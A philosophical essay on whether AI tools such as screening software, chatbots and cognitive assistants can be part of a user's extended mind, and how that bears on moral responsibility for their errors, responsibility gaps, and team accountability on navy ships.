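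Clark answers the first part by imagining Martians who store pictures of printed pages in their heads and read them later. The words in the pictures have borrowed meanings, but we would surely count the pictures as part of Martian memory. Piredda (2017) answers the second part in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. She points out that human short-term memory holds about five to seven letters, and that an animal with a different limit would still have a memory. She advises defenders of the extended mind to admit what Adams and Aizawa accuse them of. She argues that once we have a rough idea of what thinking is, coupling is the best guide to which things take part in it.

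AI makes the proposed mark harder to apply. Brains could process language and recognise faces, while phones, computers and DVD players could not, and Adams and Aizawa took this as a sign that brains process information differently. Software now does both. Their argument about meaning also fits a trained network fairly well, since nobody decided what each of its internal numbers would stand for. They could answer that networks still work on different principles from brains, or that a program with meanings of its own would be a second thinker, which does not support the claim that it is part of its user's mind.

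Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling alone doesn't prove that a tool is part of the mind. But they also admit that psychology has no settled theory of what thinking is, so their proposed mark of the cognitive can't refute the extended mind thesis either. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the thesis commits the coupling fallacy, but they require the system as a whole to take responsibility for its meaningful activity. A radiologist who finds a mistake and corrects her report might take responsibility for herself and her software together, though it is hard to see what the software would contribute to taking responsibility.

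### A test for parts

Some philosophers of science explain things by describing mechanisms, which are parts organised to do something together. *Extended cognition and constitution* suggests that this approach can help answer Adams and Aizawa, because it explains how a system can have abilities that come from its organisation. The approach also offers a test, mutual manipulability, which David Kaplan applied to the boundaries of thinking in 2012. A component belongs to a mechanism if changing the component changes what the mechanism does, and vice versa. The heart passes this test as part of the circulation, because slowing the heart slows the blood, and making someone run, which speeds up the circulation, makes the heart beat faster. Hot weather fails because it affects the circulation, but speeding up the circulation doesn't change the weather.

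*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* adapts the test to people who work with AI. Researchers would change the model's memory or training and see whether the person reasons differently, then change the person's goals or requests and see whether the model behaves differently. A pair would count as an extended system only if both effects appeared and the pair scored highly on eight measures of how well the person and the model are integrated.

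If engineers made the German screening software less sensitive, so that it no longer reacted to faint specks of calcium, they would also change how a radiologist using it reads images. Some alerts would stop appearing, she wouldn't take a second look at those images, and she would clear a few women whom she would otherwise have referred.

To test the other direction, suppose she becomes more cautious and marks an image as suspicious that she would once have cleared. The software shows an alert only when she has found nothing, so the alert for that image no longer appears. The alert therefore passes the test. The software's score for the image stays the same, because it depends on the image and not on her, so the score fails. The colonoscopy software does better because the doctor changes what it analyses when she moves the camera.

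Even if an AI clearly passed this test, that would not settle whether it is part of the user's mind. When a doctor asks a patient about his chest pain, his answers affect her diagnosis, and the illness she suspects affects what she asks and therefore what he answers. The patient passes the test because each influences the other, yet nobody thinks he is part of her mind.

The patient is part of the mechanism that produces the diagnosis, but this doesn't help a defender of the extended mind, because a cognitive system can have parts that don't think. Adams and Aizawa grant that a person and a laptop can form a single cognitive system. They point out that only some parts of a sound system make sounds, and that the amplifier and the volume control do not. In the same way, the software could belong to a system that reads mammograms while all the thinking happens in the radiologist.

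The test also requires the experimenter to say in advance what the whole is. The alert is an outside influence if the whole is the activity in the radiologist's head, but a part if the whole is the reading that she and the software produce together. The two sides disagree about this choice. The test is more useful to researchers in distributed cognition who want to know where in a screening site an error began.

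### The cheaper explanation

Rupert prefers embedded cognition because it explains the same facts as the extended mind thesis with less change to psychology, which can go on studying the person. In a later book, summarised in *The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018), Rupert adds that psychologists' models distinguish a fairly stable set of mental abilities, located in the body, from the changing circumstances in which people use them. A radiologist who works with the software on Monday and without it on Tuesday relies on the same eyesight and training each day, and we need to know about these to explain either day's work.

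Clark thinks our inner abilities are more varied than this suggests. The brain seems to use quite different processes for consciously seeing a cup and for guiding a hand towards it. It makes sense to study home audio even though its components obey different laws, so a study of minds could include tools. He thinks the extended view also explains Otto's case more simply, because it leaves out an unnecessary belief about the notebook.

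That last reply fails for the careful lawyer, because we can't explain why she checks without referring to her beliefs about the chatbot. Rupert's objection applies to every tool, but it is stronger against tools that their users have good reason to doubt.

Wheeler uses the example of a lost phone to explain what is at stake. If the numbers stored in the phone were part of its owner's memory, losing it would be like losing some neurons. If her thinking was merely embedded, the loss might be upsetting, but her mind would be intact. On both views, she will be unable to phone her friends. For the same reason, a fall in doctors' performance when a hospital switches off its software can't show which view is right.

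Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, argues more radically that, strictly speaking, only the states currently active in a person belong to her mind. The notebook affects where Otto walks only through the belief he forms when he reads it. If Twin Otto misread "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street. Inga's stored memory also affects her walk only through what she recalls, and Gertler accepts that Inga's stored beliefs, like the notebook, are outside the mind. This defeats the argument for Otto, but it would also put a radiologist's years of training outside her mind whenever she wasn't drawing on them. Clark objects that such a view shrinks the self beyond recognition.

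### Believing everything on the internet

Another objection, known as cognitive bloat, is that the thesis gives people far too many beliefs:

1. A person believes whatever is in a store that she uses constantly, reaches easily and trusts automatically.
2. Many people use some website or information service in this way.
3. So they believe everything in it, including things they have never read.

Chalmers replies that requiring automatic trust already removes some of the bloat, and that requiring past endorsement might remove more. He would happily accept whatever remained as surprising but correct.

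In *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion*, Piredda and Di Francesco (2020) think there is a dilemma over whether a person must have consciously endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief. If this condition is dropped, Otto would believe thousands of phone numbers before he called the service that supplies them. If it is kept, beliefs in notebooks would have to meet a condition that beliefs in heads do not, since people form many beliefs without noticing. Conscious endorsement also seems to happen inside the person, so requiring it would give the inner mind back the special status that the extended mind thesis was meant to remove. Piredda and Di Francesco would drop the condition but keep a role for consciousness, based on people's direct access to their own mental states, which people act on without asking whose they are.

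The bloat is worse with a chatbot. A website has definite contents, whereas a chatbot composes its answers and may give opposite ones to two wordings of the same question. If those answers counted as beliefs, a lawyer who trusted them all would believe, before typing anything, both that a deadline had passed and that it had not. People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, but not because of how they might later phrase a question.

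This is a serious problem for extended belief, with or without AI. It doesn't affect live processes such as the colonoscopy boxes, which don't store beliefs.

### The boundary at perception and action

Chalmers considers one objection far stronger than the rest. He remembers the philosopher Philip Pettit raising a version of it in 1995, when Chalmers first presented the extended mind at a conference in Florence.

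1. The mind consists of what happens between perceiving and acting.
2. People are connected to their notebooks, phones and screens only through perceiving and acting.
3. So these things are outside the mind.

The objection explains why Diva's circuit bothers almost nobody, since she doesn't have to look at it or press anything. Chalmers can't dispute the second premise, because his revised thesis is about things that people interact with through their senses and movements. He rejects the first, even if this means revising how we ordinarily talk about minds. He argues that a state's role is what matters for explaining behaviour, and that an entry Otto has to read can play much the same role as a memory. He doesn't regard the objection as decisive, but it still gives him doubts about the thesis.

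Clark discusses several reasons for placing the mind's boundary at perception. One is that Otto could misread his notebook. Clark replies that Inga could also misremember the address if something disturbed her while she was recalling it. Kim Sterelny gives a better reason. The parts of a body have evolved to cooperate, so they can mostly rely on each other's signals, but perception takes in a public world where others may be trying to deceive us. For example, a cat crossing a lawn stops and looks hard even when the way seems clear.

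Clark answers that people often don't check what they see. Film viewers can miss large changes to a scene when they are attending to something else, and stage magicians depend on this. He thinks this trust in our surroundings supports the idea of the extended mind. The same trust makes a magician's audience easy to fool, so Sterelny's point is still a good reason to be cautious about what we let into our minds.

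If the boundary holds, it excludes every AI tool that people use through a screen, but not an implant that feeds the same software's results directly into a doctor's visual system. Two doctors could rely on the same software in nearly the same way, and only the one with the implant would have an extended mind. Clark and Chalmers think such cases show that the boundary is arbitrary, but someone who accepts the first premise will find this result unsurprising, and neither side has an argument that should convince the other.

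### Updates, owners and agents

If the objections so far are right, neither Otto's notebook nor any software is part of his mind. AI also has features that notebooks usually lack. The first is that it can change without its user knowing.

Gertler imagines someone secretly replacing Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy that gives the museum's address as 51st Street. If Otto consults the copy to find out what he believes, he will be wrong about his own beliefs, because it has not been with him long enough to contain them. Such a swap would be bizarre for Otto but is fairly ordinary for people who use online software, since the supplier can replace the model overnight and keep the name. Brains also change without their owners noticing, for instance in a small stroke, so the objection is not decisive. But the user's trust was based on the old version, and a tool that changes every few weeks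 may never stay the same long enough to contain the user's beliefs. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by keeping one version and announcing any change.

The company that makes these changes raises a further objection. Gertler's character Elsa gets her current beliefs directly from a demon. She once thought he was virtuous and let him do as he liked with her thoughts, so she arguably meets all four trust-and-glue conditions, which would make the demon part of her mind. But if Elsa read Descartes and wondered whether a demon was controlling her, she would surely be wondering about something outside herself.

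Defenders can reply that something can be part of a person's mind even if other people have power over it, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's memory. On this view, a company that secretly altered a trusted chatbot would be interfering with its users' minds, which might be a reason to forbid such changes. The reply works well for occasional tampering. But Elsa's demon supplies everything, and a company's choices about training and instructions affect every answer its chatbot gives, so it is hard to say what the user's own, untampered version would be. The objection is weaker for software whose output the user checks, but a user who checks doesn't meet the condition of automatic endorsement.

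Hidden workings alone don't disqualify a tool from being part of the mind, because nobody can observe how her own brain recognises a face. Wheeler is more worried about tools that users also stop noticing, as a skilled carpenter stops noticing the hammer and a blind person feels the ground through her cane rather than the cane itself. Some philosophers think a tool must go unnoticed in this way before it can become part of the user's mind. Wheeler doesn't defend that requirement, but he works out what it would imply for AI.

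Wheeler starts from an experiment published in 2013, in which researchers altered photographs of cars so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. An image-recognition network that had classified cars correctly no longer recognised these as cars. Designers can train a network on such examples, but Wheeler expects new ones to turn up, and he concludes that networks may sort the world differently from the people who use them. A headset might use such a network to label situations for a wearer who has grown so used to the labels that she no longer notices them. The network's categories could then affect how she treats other people without her realising it. If the extended mind thesis is true, those categories would be on their way to becoming her own unconscious beliefs, and others might judge her for them.

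Wheeler advises designing risky tools so that people notice them, and accepting that this means building for embedded minds rather than extended ones. Simple tools that carry no such risk can continue to go unnoticed. Wheeler has argued for the extended mind elsewhere, and he thinks that minds may well be able to extend into AI, but that we should sometimes prevent it.

Wheeler doesn't want tools that constantly interrupt, either. In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, he compares the ideal to a road sign, which a driver notices and can question without stopping the car. His example is a device that researchers clipped to supermarket trolleys. Lights showed how far a product had travelled, and a simple face showed how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said the device didn't disturb them, although it slowed them down. They checked more alternatives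 when the face was neutral or unhappy than when it was happy. The device was not AI, so it is only a model for how AI might behave. The German screening alert has a similar design, since the radiologist notices and can reject it.

If a tool had to go unnoticed to be part of the mind, the colonoscopy boxes would stop being part of the doctor's mind whenever she noticed them as boxes. That requirement may be too strict. Wheeler mentions that people can observe their own brain activity with biofeedback equipment, and no one thinks that the brain then stops being part of the mind. His advice doesn't depend on the requirement, because a tool that steers people without their noticing is dangerous whether or not it is part of them.

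Agents that pursue tasks on their own are the clearest case for the critics. Keith Butler objected early on that the brain always has the final say over what a person does, so things outside it can't belong to the mind. Clark replied that most of the brain doesn't have the final say either, and that Butler's rule might reduce the mind to the frontal lobes. This reply works well for a notebook, which makes no choices. It works less well for an agent that plans its own steps and decides when it has finished, because the agent is then more like a collaborator (A + E) than like part of an extended person (A[E]). Critics can reach this conclusion without a theory of what thinking is or a boundary at perception. Both sides agree that extension requires at least a close, continuing interaction, and that interaction is missing while the agent works alone. Clark can accept this without giving up the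 thesis, because he and Chalmers claimed that minds would extend in some easily imaginable circumstances and left open how often this happens.

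## Does responsibility change if the AI is part of the user?

If the critics are wrong about at least some AI tools, the software that analyzes a colonoscopy video may be part of how the doctor sees. We need an account of what makes a person responsible for anything before we can say how much she is to blame when the software misses a polyp. She might be as much to blame as if she had looked away, because the software's miss is also hers. Or she might be less to blame, because a tool that guides her attention takes away some of her control.

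### Control, knowledge and earlier choices

Most philosophers agree that a person is morally responsible for something only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Control usually means being able to recognise and act on reasons for and against an action. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is on it, making her fall. As a first approximation, John is to blame only if he was aware that he was starting the treadmill under Mary and of what made that wrong. Many philosophers find this too strict, and think that people can be directly responsible for things they do without being aware of them.

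People can also be to blame for a harm when they fail one of the conditions at the time it happens. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he had control earlier, when he chose to drink knowing he would drive home. Philosophers call this appeal to an earlier choice tracing. *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this kind of responsibility derivative, because the driver met all the conditions only earlier. With AI, the earlier choice might be to adopt a tool, to skip the training for it or to stop checking its results.

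Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice works only if that choice was blameworthy. A radiologist who starts using software after reading a careful trial of it has done nothing wrong, and she can't foresee that an update two years later will make it miss tumours. Often there is no choice to trace back to. She may check every result in the first month, most of them in the sixth and hardly any by the end of the year, without deciding to stop.

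Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, objects that the standard tracing account defines control too narrowly, and he bases control on the person's capacities instead. Roughly, the radiologist may be to blame for missing something if she was able to notice it and we could reasonably expect her to, even if she never chose to be careless. This account suits AI better, because people often come to rely on AI gradually.

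*Tracing the Epistemic Condition* explores replacing tracing with blame for recklessness or negligence. A hospital that installs untested software is reckless when it does so, even if the software never misses a tumour. If we blame hospitals for that recklessness, two that take the same risk deserve the same blame, even if the software misses a tumour at only one of them.

Tracing is also a poor guide to responsibility for what a machine writes or says. Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich's *Neuro-ProsthEthics* (2024) includes a chapter by Stephen Rainey on devices that turn brain activity into speech. Rainey thinks tracing can give a rough account of who is responsible for the consequences of the speech, but is not enough when its content is what matters. The same seems true of the lawyer who drafts with a chatbot. If she decided in January to use it, she accepted a risk of errors, but that decision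 doesn't explain why she is responsible for a particular false accusation in a brief she files in June. She is responsible because she read the brief, or should have, and filed it.

### Are the tool's errors its user's errors?

In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink imagine a recruitment consultant, Janet, who relies so heavily on an AI system to evaluate candidates that it meets the conditions for being part of her mind. The system turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. If it is merely a tool, attention turns to its developer, since Janet was using opaque software that somebody else made. If it is part of her mind, the biased decisions came from her own cognitive processes, and we normally hold people responsible for the decisions they reach.

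Clowes and colleagues support the second verdict with the case of Anna, an architect who designs buildings with drawing software. Nobody would credit the software's creator for her designs. She knows how to use the program and directs the flow of information between herself and it. That is a good reason to credit her, whether or not the software is part of her mind. We praise violinists for their playing without thinking that the violin is part of them.

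The argument about Janet assumes that people are responsible for whatever their own minds produce, but lapses of memory show that this isn't always true. Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who has told her that he is allergic to it. She is to blame if she forgot because she was planning her holiday while he spoke, but not if a small stroke that morning destroyed the memory, even though the damaged part of her brain was part of her. By the parity principle, we should treat Janet's software the same way. If it is part of her, its errors are hers in the sense that they happened in her, but we still have to ask whether she could have known about them and prevented them.

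She might have discovered the bias by counting the women on her shortlists every few months. If so, she deserves some blame even if the system is only a tool, because owners are often to blame for what their tools do. A driver who ignores a noise from his brakes, for example, is to blame if they fail. If no reasonable check would have revealed the bias, she has a good excuse whether the system is a tool or part of her.

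The extended view also seems to make Janet guilty because one of its conditions for extension is that she accepts what the system tells her without scrutiny, and a rejected candidate would blame her for doing that. So the people whose tools best meet the trust-and-glue conditions will often be to blame for the tools' errors, but because they don't check the output, not because the tools are part of their minds.

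### When the tool steers the user

Clowes and colleagues also describe a person who decides to go on a diet while her AI extender, which has learned her old habits, keeps showing her takeaway offers. Eventually an unexpected pizza arrives. The extender has given her more temptation to resist, but she can still choose not to eat the pizza. If she eats it, the extender's interference may reduce her blame without removing it.

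Some tools might do more than tempt. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, ask whether an AI extender can change a person's status as a moral agent, meaning someone whom it makes sense to hold responsible at all. They slightly modify three conditions from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. A moral agent is a person who is:

1. able to choose freely,
2. able to weigh moral reasons and work out from them what she should do, and
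3. motivated to do what she has concluded is right, and able to do it.

These capacities can be more or less reliable, and a person may have one in some situations but not in others. An extender affects someone's status if adding or removing it changes whether she meets a condition, perhaps only in one part of her life. Telakivi and colleagues test this with imaginary users of hypothetical devices, though much of the technology for these devices exists.

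Riku can't recognise other people's emotions. He would like to take them into account, but he often fails to notice that he has upset someone, so he can't deliberate about how to respond and doesn't meet the second condition. He then starts wearing a smart helmet that detects emotions from people's faces, movements and tone of voice. Once he is used to it and draws on its information when he decides how to act, Telakivi and colleagues consider him morally responsible in a whole class of social situations where he was previously exempt from blame.

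Reko meets all three conditions at first. He is busy with his job, his children's hobbies and his old friends, so he installs a cognitive assistant on his phone and connects it to wearable devices. It schedules his tasks, drafts his messages and sometimes advises him to drop a commitment. After a while he feels he is no longer in charge. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that his decisions now come from the device rather than from his own free choice, so he no longer fully meets the first condition.

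Reko's feeling is weak evidence of this, since people can be wrong about how much control they have. His response to bad advice would be better evidence. Suppose the assistant tells him to skip a friend's funeral to finish a report. If he would see that this is wrong and go to the funeral, he still has enough control to deserve blame for some of the smaller things he lets it decide. If he would stay at his desk without questioning the advice, he has lost much of his control, and the question is whether he should have noticed this earlier.

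Telakivi and colleagues say that our judgment of users like Reko should depend on whether they chose the device and knew its risks, which amounts to tracing. They add that such choices become less free as more of life depends on the technology. A radiologist whose hospital requires her to use certain software has much less choice than Reko had. Reko would probably recover his capacity if he stopped using the assistant, although the habit may be hard to break and his ability to plan may have faded.

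So a tool that steers its user can reduce her blame, but only as far as it reduces her ability to respond to reasons, and only if she isn't to blame for letting it do so. Praise works a little differently. In another example from Telakivi and colleagues, a young athlete called Ilari has anxiety attacks that drive him to disturb and bully his teammates. His coach praises him on the rare occasions when he stays calm. A smartwatch that warns him of an attack makes staying calm much easier. He is now more fully responsible for how he behaves, but he may deserve less praise for behaving well because it no longer takes heroic effort.

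### Which tools belong to the agent?

Telakivi and colleagues notice that we react differently to these two cases, even though in each one a device has taken over part of a person's thinking. We readily say that Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent, which Riku alone would not be. We are less inclined to say that Reko and his assistant together make up a defective agent. It seems more natural to call Reko a moral agent whom the technology is holding back.

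To explain this, Telakivi and colleagues distinguish the boundary of a cognitive system from the boundary of an agent. The first depends on how the processing works, and the second depends on what we need to include to judge whether someone is in control of what he does or is a victim of manipulation. Being an agent depends on having the right cognitive capacities, but the two boundaries need not be in the same place. Reko's assistant could be part of the system that does his planning and still be outside Reko the agent. They suggest that the capacities that make someone a moral agent belong to the agent. If so, the helmet is part of Riku the agent because it helps to create his moral agency, while the assistant is outside Reko the agent because it suppresses his.

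This distinction is useful because it lets us say that the software is part of her thinking without concluding that its errors are her fault. But it also means we can't use the boundary of the agent to decide who is responsible, because we would have to work out whether a device helps or hinders someone's moral capacities before we could say whether it is part of him. Riku is responsible for comforting a friend because he can now see that the friend is upset. Saying that the helmet is part of Riku gives us no further reason to hold him responsible.

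Devices that usually help and sometimes fail are harder to classify. Jari, another of the imaginary users, buys a memory enhancer that brings back real events from his past but occasionally shows him vivid images of things that never happened. Under the suggestion, the enhancer seems to be part of Jari when it works but not when it fails. Most AI tools in hospitals and law firms also usually help and sometimes fail. For a particular error, it is simpler to ask whether the user could have recognised it.

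### What stays the same on either view

Telakivi and colleagues take Clowes, Smart and Heersmink to say that the biggest open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation are exactly the same on the extended and embedded views. Clowes and colleagues make the more cautious claim that some ethical concerns remain when we move from one view to the other. They also use the example of Janet to suggest that responsibility may fall on different people depending on the view.

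For harm to third parties, the bolder claim seems close to the truth. Suppose a doctor keeps a file on her patients that meets all the trust-and-glue conditions, and it records that one of them is allergic to penicillin. She prescribes him penicillin without opening the file. On the extended view, she already believed he was allergic but forgot, while on the embedded view, she didn't know and should have looked. Either way, she made the same avoidable mistake, and it's hard to see why the patient should blame her more in one case than in the other.

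The choice between the embedded and extended views could matter more for wrongs against the user. If a hospital overnight cancels software that an expert relies on, it may be taking away a tool, on the embedded view, or damaging her mind, on the extended view. Clowes and colleagues think the embedded view may not adequately account for people's autonomy and dignity, while the extended view may wrongly treat claims about property as claims about persons.

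Even here, the extended view doesn't always settle what a company should do. In another of their examples, someone relies on an app for facts about women's basketball, and its maker finds a bug that makes some answers wrong. Fixing the bug without telling her would change her beliefs, breaking a rule against altering people's minds without their consent. But she expects correct answers, so leaving the bug in place seems just as bad. To ask for her consent, the company would have to know who she is, which would put her privacy at risk.

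### The responsibility gap

So far, someone could usually have prevented the harm. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that there may be no such person when the machine can learn.

Matthias starts from the usual rule that the operator of a machine is responsible as long as the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode and the user had no way to control it. The manufacturer in effect transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because nobody can predict exactly what it will do. Neither party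 then has enough control to be responsible, and Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer isn't to blame if the system tells a healthy person that she has cancer, as long as the machine's limits were clear beforehand. He considers having an expert check each diagnosis, but this would defeat the purpose of a machine built for places without experts. When a doctor works with an AI system, an expert is present, so this argument for a responsibility gap is weaker. It still applies to errors that the doctor could not reasonably catch.

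Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. He argues in three steps:

1. War can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. We owe this to our enemies as a minimum of respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.
2. For deaths that a truly autonomous weapon causes, neither its designers, nor the officer who sent it, nor the weapon itself can fairly be responsible.
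3. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The second step depends on how autonomous the weapon is. The more its actions come from its own ends, the less we can attribute them to the people who built or sent it. We can't meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow, quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), says that blaming an officer would sometimes mean holding them responsible for "actions over which they had no control". Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects combat to become too fast for human approval.

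Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, because people still decide how much testing a machine needs, how many errors are acceptable and where to use it. If the machine makes more errors than it should, one of those people has probably failed in a duty. If it makes no more errors than a reasonable society would accept, the harm is an accident and nobody is to blame. This argument fits Matthias's cancer detector fairly well, since the false alarms were a known drawback of a sensible design. It is less convincing when dozens of people each made a small, defensible choice, because the harm may have been avoidable even though no particular person should have avoided it.

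A milder reply is that the gap exists but does little harm. In an example from Matthias that supports this reply, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. We could similarly compensate the victims of AI errors from insurance or taxes. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that blame also gives people a reason to be careful, and that victims who find no proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. A compensation fund would do nothing to encourage care or prevent scapegoating.

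Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the problem is real, but that Matthias described only the first of their four gaps, the one in culpability. A doctor who can't explain to a patient why she reached a diagnosis leaves a gap in moral accountability, and a public agency that can't explain its decisions to citizens leaves one in public accountability. The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises when engineers, managers or users are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. Large organisations produced some of these gaps long before AI did. It helps to separate the gaps because their remedies differ. Software that shows how it reached a result might help the doctor explain a wrong diagnosis to her patient, even if nobody is culpable for the error.

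Others propose that someone should volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous robots do. *Meaningful Responsibilisation* (2026) applies a similar idea to medicine. On this account, doctors may not be responsible in the traditional sense for what AI causes, but they can take responsibility for it because of their expertise and their professional duties to patients. This is a reasonable way to decide who has to talk to the patient and put things right, but it can't make a doctor culpable for an error she had no way of knowing about.

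### Does extension close the gap?

If the AI is part of the doctor, there seems to be no responsibility gap, because no separate machine is making decisions that no one controls. Noller (2025) treats language models as elements of extended human agency, not as moral subjects in their own right. That rules out blaming the model, but it doesn't show that any person deserves the blame.

Marco Stier addresses this question in *Who is to Blame?*, a chapter on doctors who use AI to support their decisions. As Heinrichs and colleagues summarise it, Stier begins with a dilemma. Doctors can refuse to use AI and perhaps deny patients the best care, or use it and perhaps make it impossible to assign responsibility properly. He then considers treating the doctor and the AI as one coupled cognitive system, as the extended mind thesis allows. He concludes that a responsibility gap remains even then, and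 he is pessimistic about closing it.

The conditions of control and knowledge support Stier's conclusion. Calling software part of a doctor doesn't let her see inside it, correct it or predict when it will fail. If she could not have known about an error before, she still could not have known about it, just as a doctor can't foresee her own stroke. Locating the error in the doctor doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame for it. If we blame her anyway, we make her bear the consequences of the responsibility gap without closing it.

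Some developers and employers would benefit from this confusion. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that the developer's responsibility "may be diluted" if we see users as extended humans who remain in control. They compare this to software licences, in which manufacturers usually make the user responsible. They also expect companies to prefer extended humans wherever the law forbids a machine to work alone or requires human supervision. If regulators restrict only autonomous systems, employers could use people to get around the restriction. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call such people extended "zombies".

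Suppose the law doesn't allow software to clear mammograms by itself, so a clinic hires a radiologist to approve 900 of the software's results a day. She signs every report, which makes her A[E] on paper, a doctor extended by a tool, but in practice she is closer to A ← E, a doctor whom the tool has replaced. The clinic gets an autonomous system and someone to blame for its mistakes. Her signature shows that she accepted the job, perhaps because she needed it, but at about 30 seconds per patient she has very little control over the results. Most of the blame for a missed cancer should fall on whoever set that pace.

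### One missed tumour

Less extreme cases are harder, because the doctor does have some control. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan with software that circles possible tumours, and the software misses a small tumour close to the heart. She looks at that area only quickly, because the software usually catches things there, and she clears the patient. Ten months later, another doctor finds that the patient has advanced lung cancer.

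The developer's tests had shown that the software misses one in five tumours near the heart, compared with one in twenty elsewhere, and the developer mentioned this on page 60 of the manual. The hospital cut the time for each scan by a third when it bought the software, and never told its radiologists about the higher miss rate near the heart.

An investigator could describe the miss in three ways, which would lead to different demands on the people involved:

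| Description | Doctor | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own error, since the software is part of how she reads | She has to explain why she overlooked the tumour. She is to blame if a careful colleague would have looked longer. | It reviews her work and perhaps retrains her. In many countries it would have to pay for her negligence. | It has little to answer for. |
| A tool failure | She has to explain her report, but has an excuse unless she knew of the weak spot or should have known. | It has to explain why it chose this software and how it tested it. | It has to fix the weak spot and warn other hospitals. It may have to pay if the law counts the software as defective. |
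| A joint failure | She answers for the quick look. | It answers for the shorter reading time and for not passing on the warning. | It answers for hiding an important warning on page 60. |

The first description would let the developer escape responsibility, and retraining one radiologist would not help patients elsewhere with tumours near the heart. The second would overlook that she could have looked properly and didn't. The third fits the facts best, because the shorter reading time made her depend more on the software where it was weakest.

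When a failure is joint, each party may blame the other two. In a *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'* (2022), Sprevak discusses the observation that blame for misconduct in scientific teams generally falls on one individual, even though the team produced the work. The radiologist, whose name is on the report, is the obvious candidate here. Hanson, in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, would instead assign moral responsibility to the whole combination of people and things that acted. Whether such a combination can deserve blame is a question about group responsibility, but an investigator does not need to answer it to ask what each party knew and could have done.

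Those facts affect the verdict more than whether we describe the software as part of the radiologist's mind. If she had read page 60 and still gave the area only a quick look, she would deserve much more of the blame, even if the software is just a tool. If the developer had concealed its test results, it would deserve most of the blame, even if the software is part of her mind, just as a surgeon who secretly damaged her eyesight would. If she had looked carefully, the hospital had allowed enough time, and no reasonable test could have revealed the weak spot, nobody would be to blame, although the hospital would still have to explain the miss to the patient.

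## Can a human-AI team be responsible as a team?

The radiologist, the hospital and the developer all contributed to missing the tumour near the heart, and an investigator can judge each of them separately. Hanson would instead blame the whole combination of people and software. That would help when nobody can work out who did what, but only if the combination can deserve blame. Navies had teams whose thinking was spread across many people and instruments long before hospitals had AI, and they had a simple rule about who was responsible for the result.

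### Finding a ship's position

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats the navigation team of a US Navy ship as one system that computes where the ship is. On the open sea, one person can usually do this work. Near a harbour it takes up to ten people, who repeat the same cycle about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarise the steps:

1. A sailor on each side of the ship looks at landmarks through a sight called an alidade and reads off their compass bearings.
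2. The sailors report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter draws a line on the chart for each of three bearings. The lines form a small triangle, which marks the ship's position.
4. The navigator and an assistant supervise the work and compare the position with other readings, such as depth and radar.

Sailors work out the position, which they call a fix, together. Those who take the bearings may think of each one only as three digits, not as a direction. The plotter turns the digits back into directions, but relies on the others' sightings. Hutchins (1993), in *Learning to navigate*, describes such results as joint accomplishments, "not attributable to any individual".

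Hutchins (1991) gives more striking evidence in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, which describes how a large ship lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering harbour. After some chaos, the team settled into a new division of labour, as good as we might hope for from a designer. Much of it arose because each person adjusted to the task in front of him without thinking about the whole. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. "Discovered" may be too generous a word, since walkers can wear a good path across a field without planning it, and we don't usually credit them with a collective mind.

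Accountability on a navy ship is much more concentrated. The conning officer is responsible for the ship's movement, and the commanding officer is responsible for the whole ship. *The Commanding Officer*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), makes the commanding officer's responsibility "absolute" unless a competent authority has relieved them of it. Delegating authority doesn't reduce that responsibility (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A local pilot who comes aboard to guide the ship is "merely an adviser", except in the Panama Canal (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

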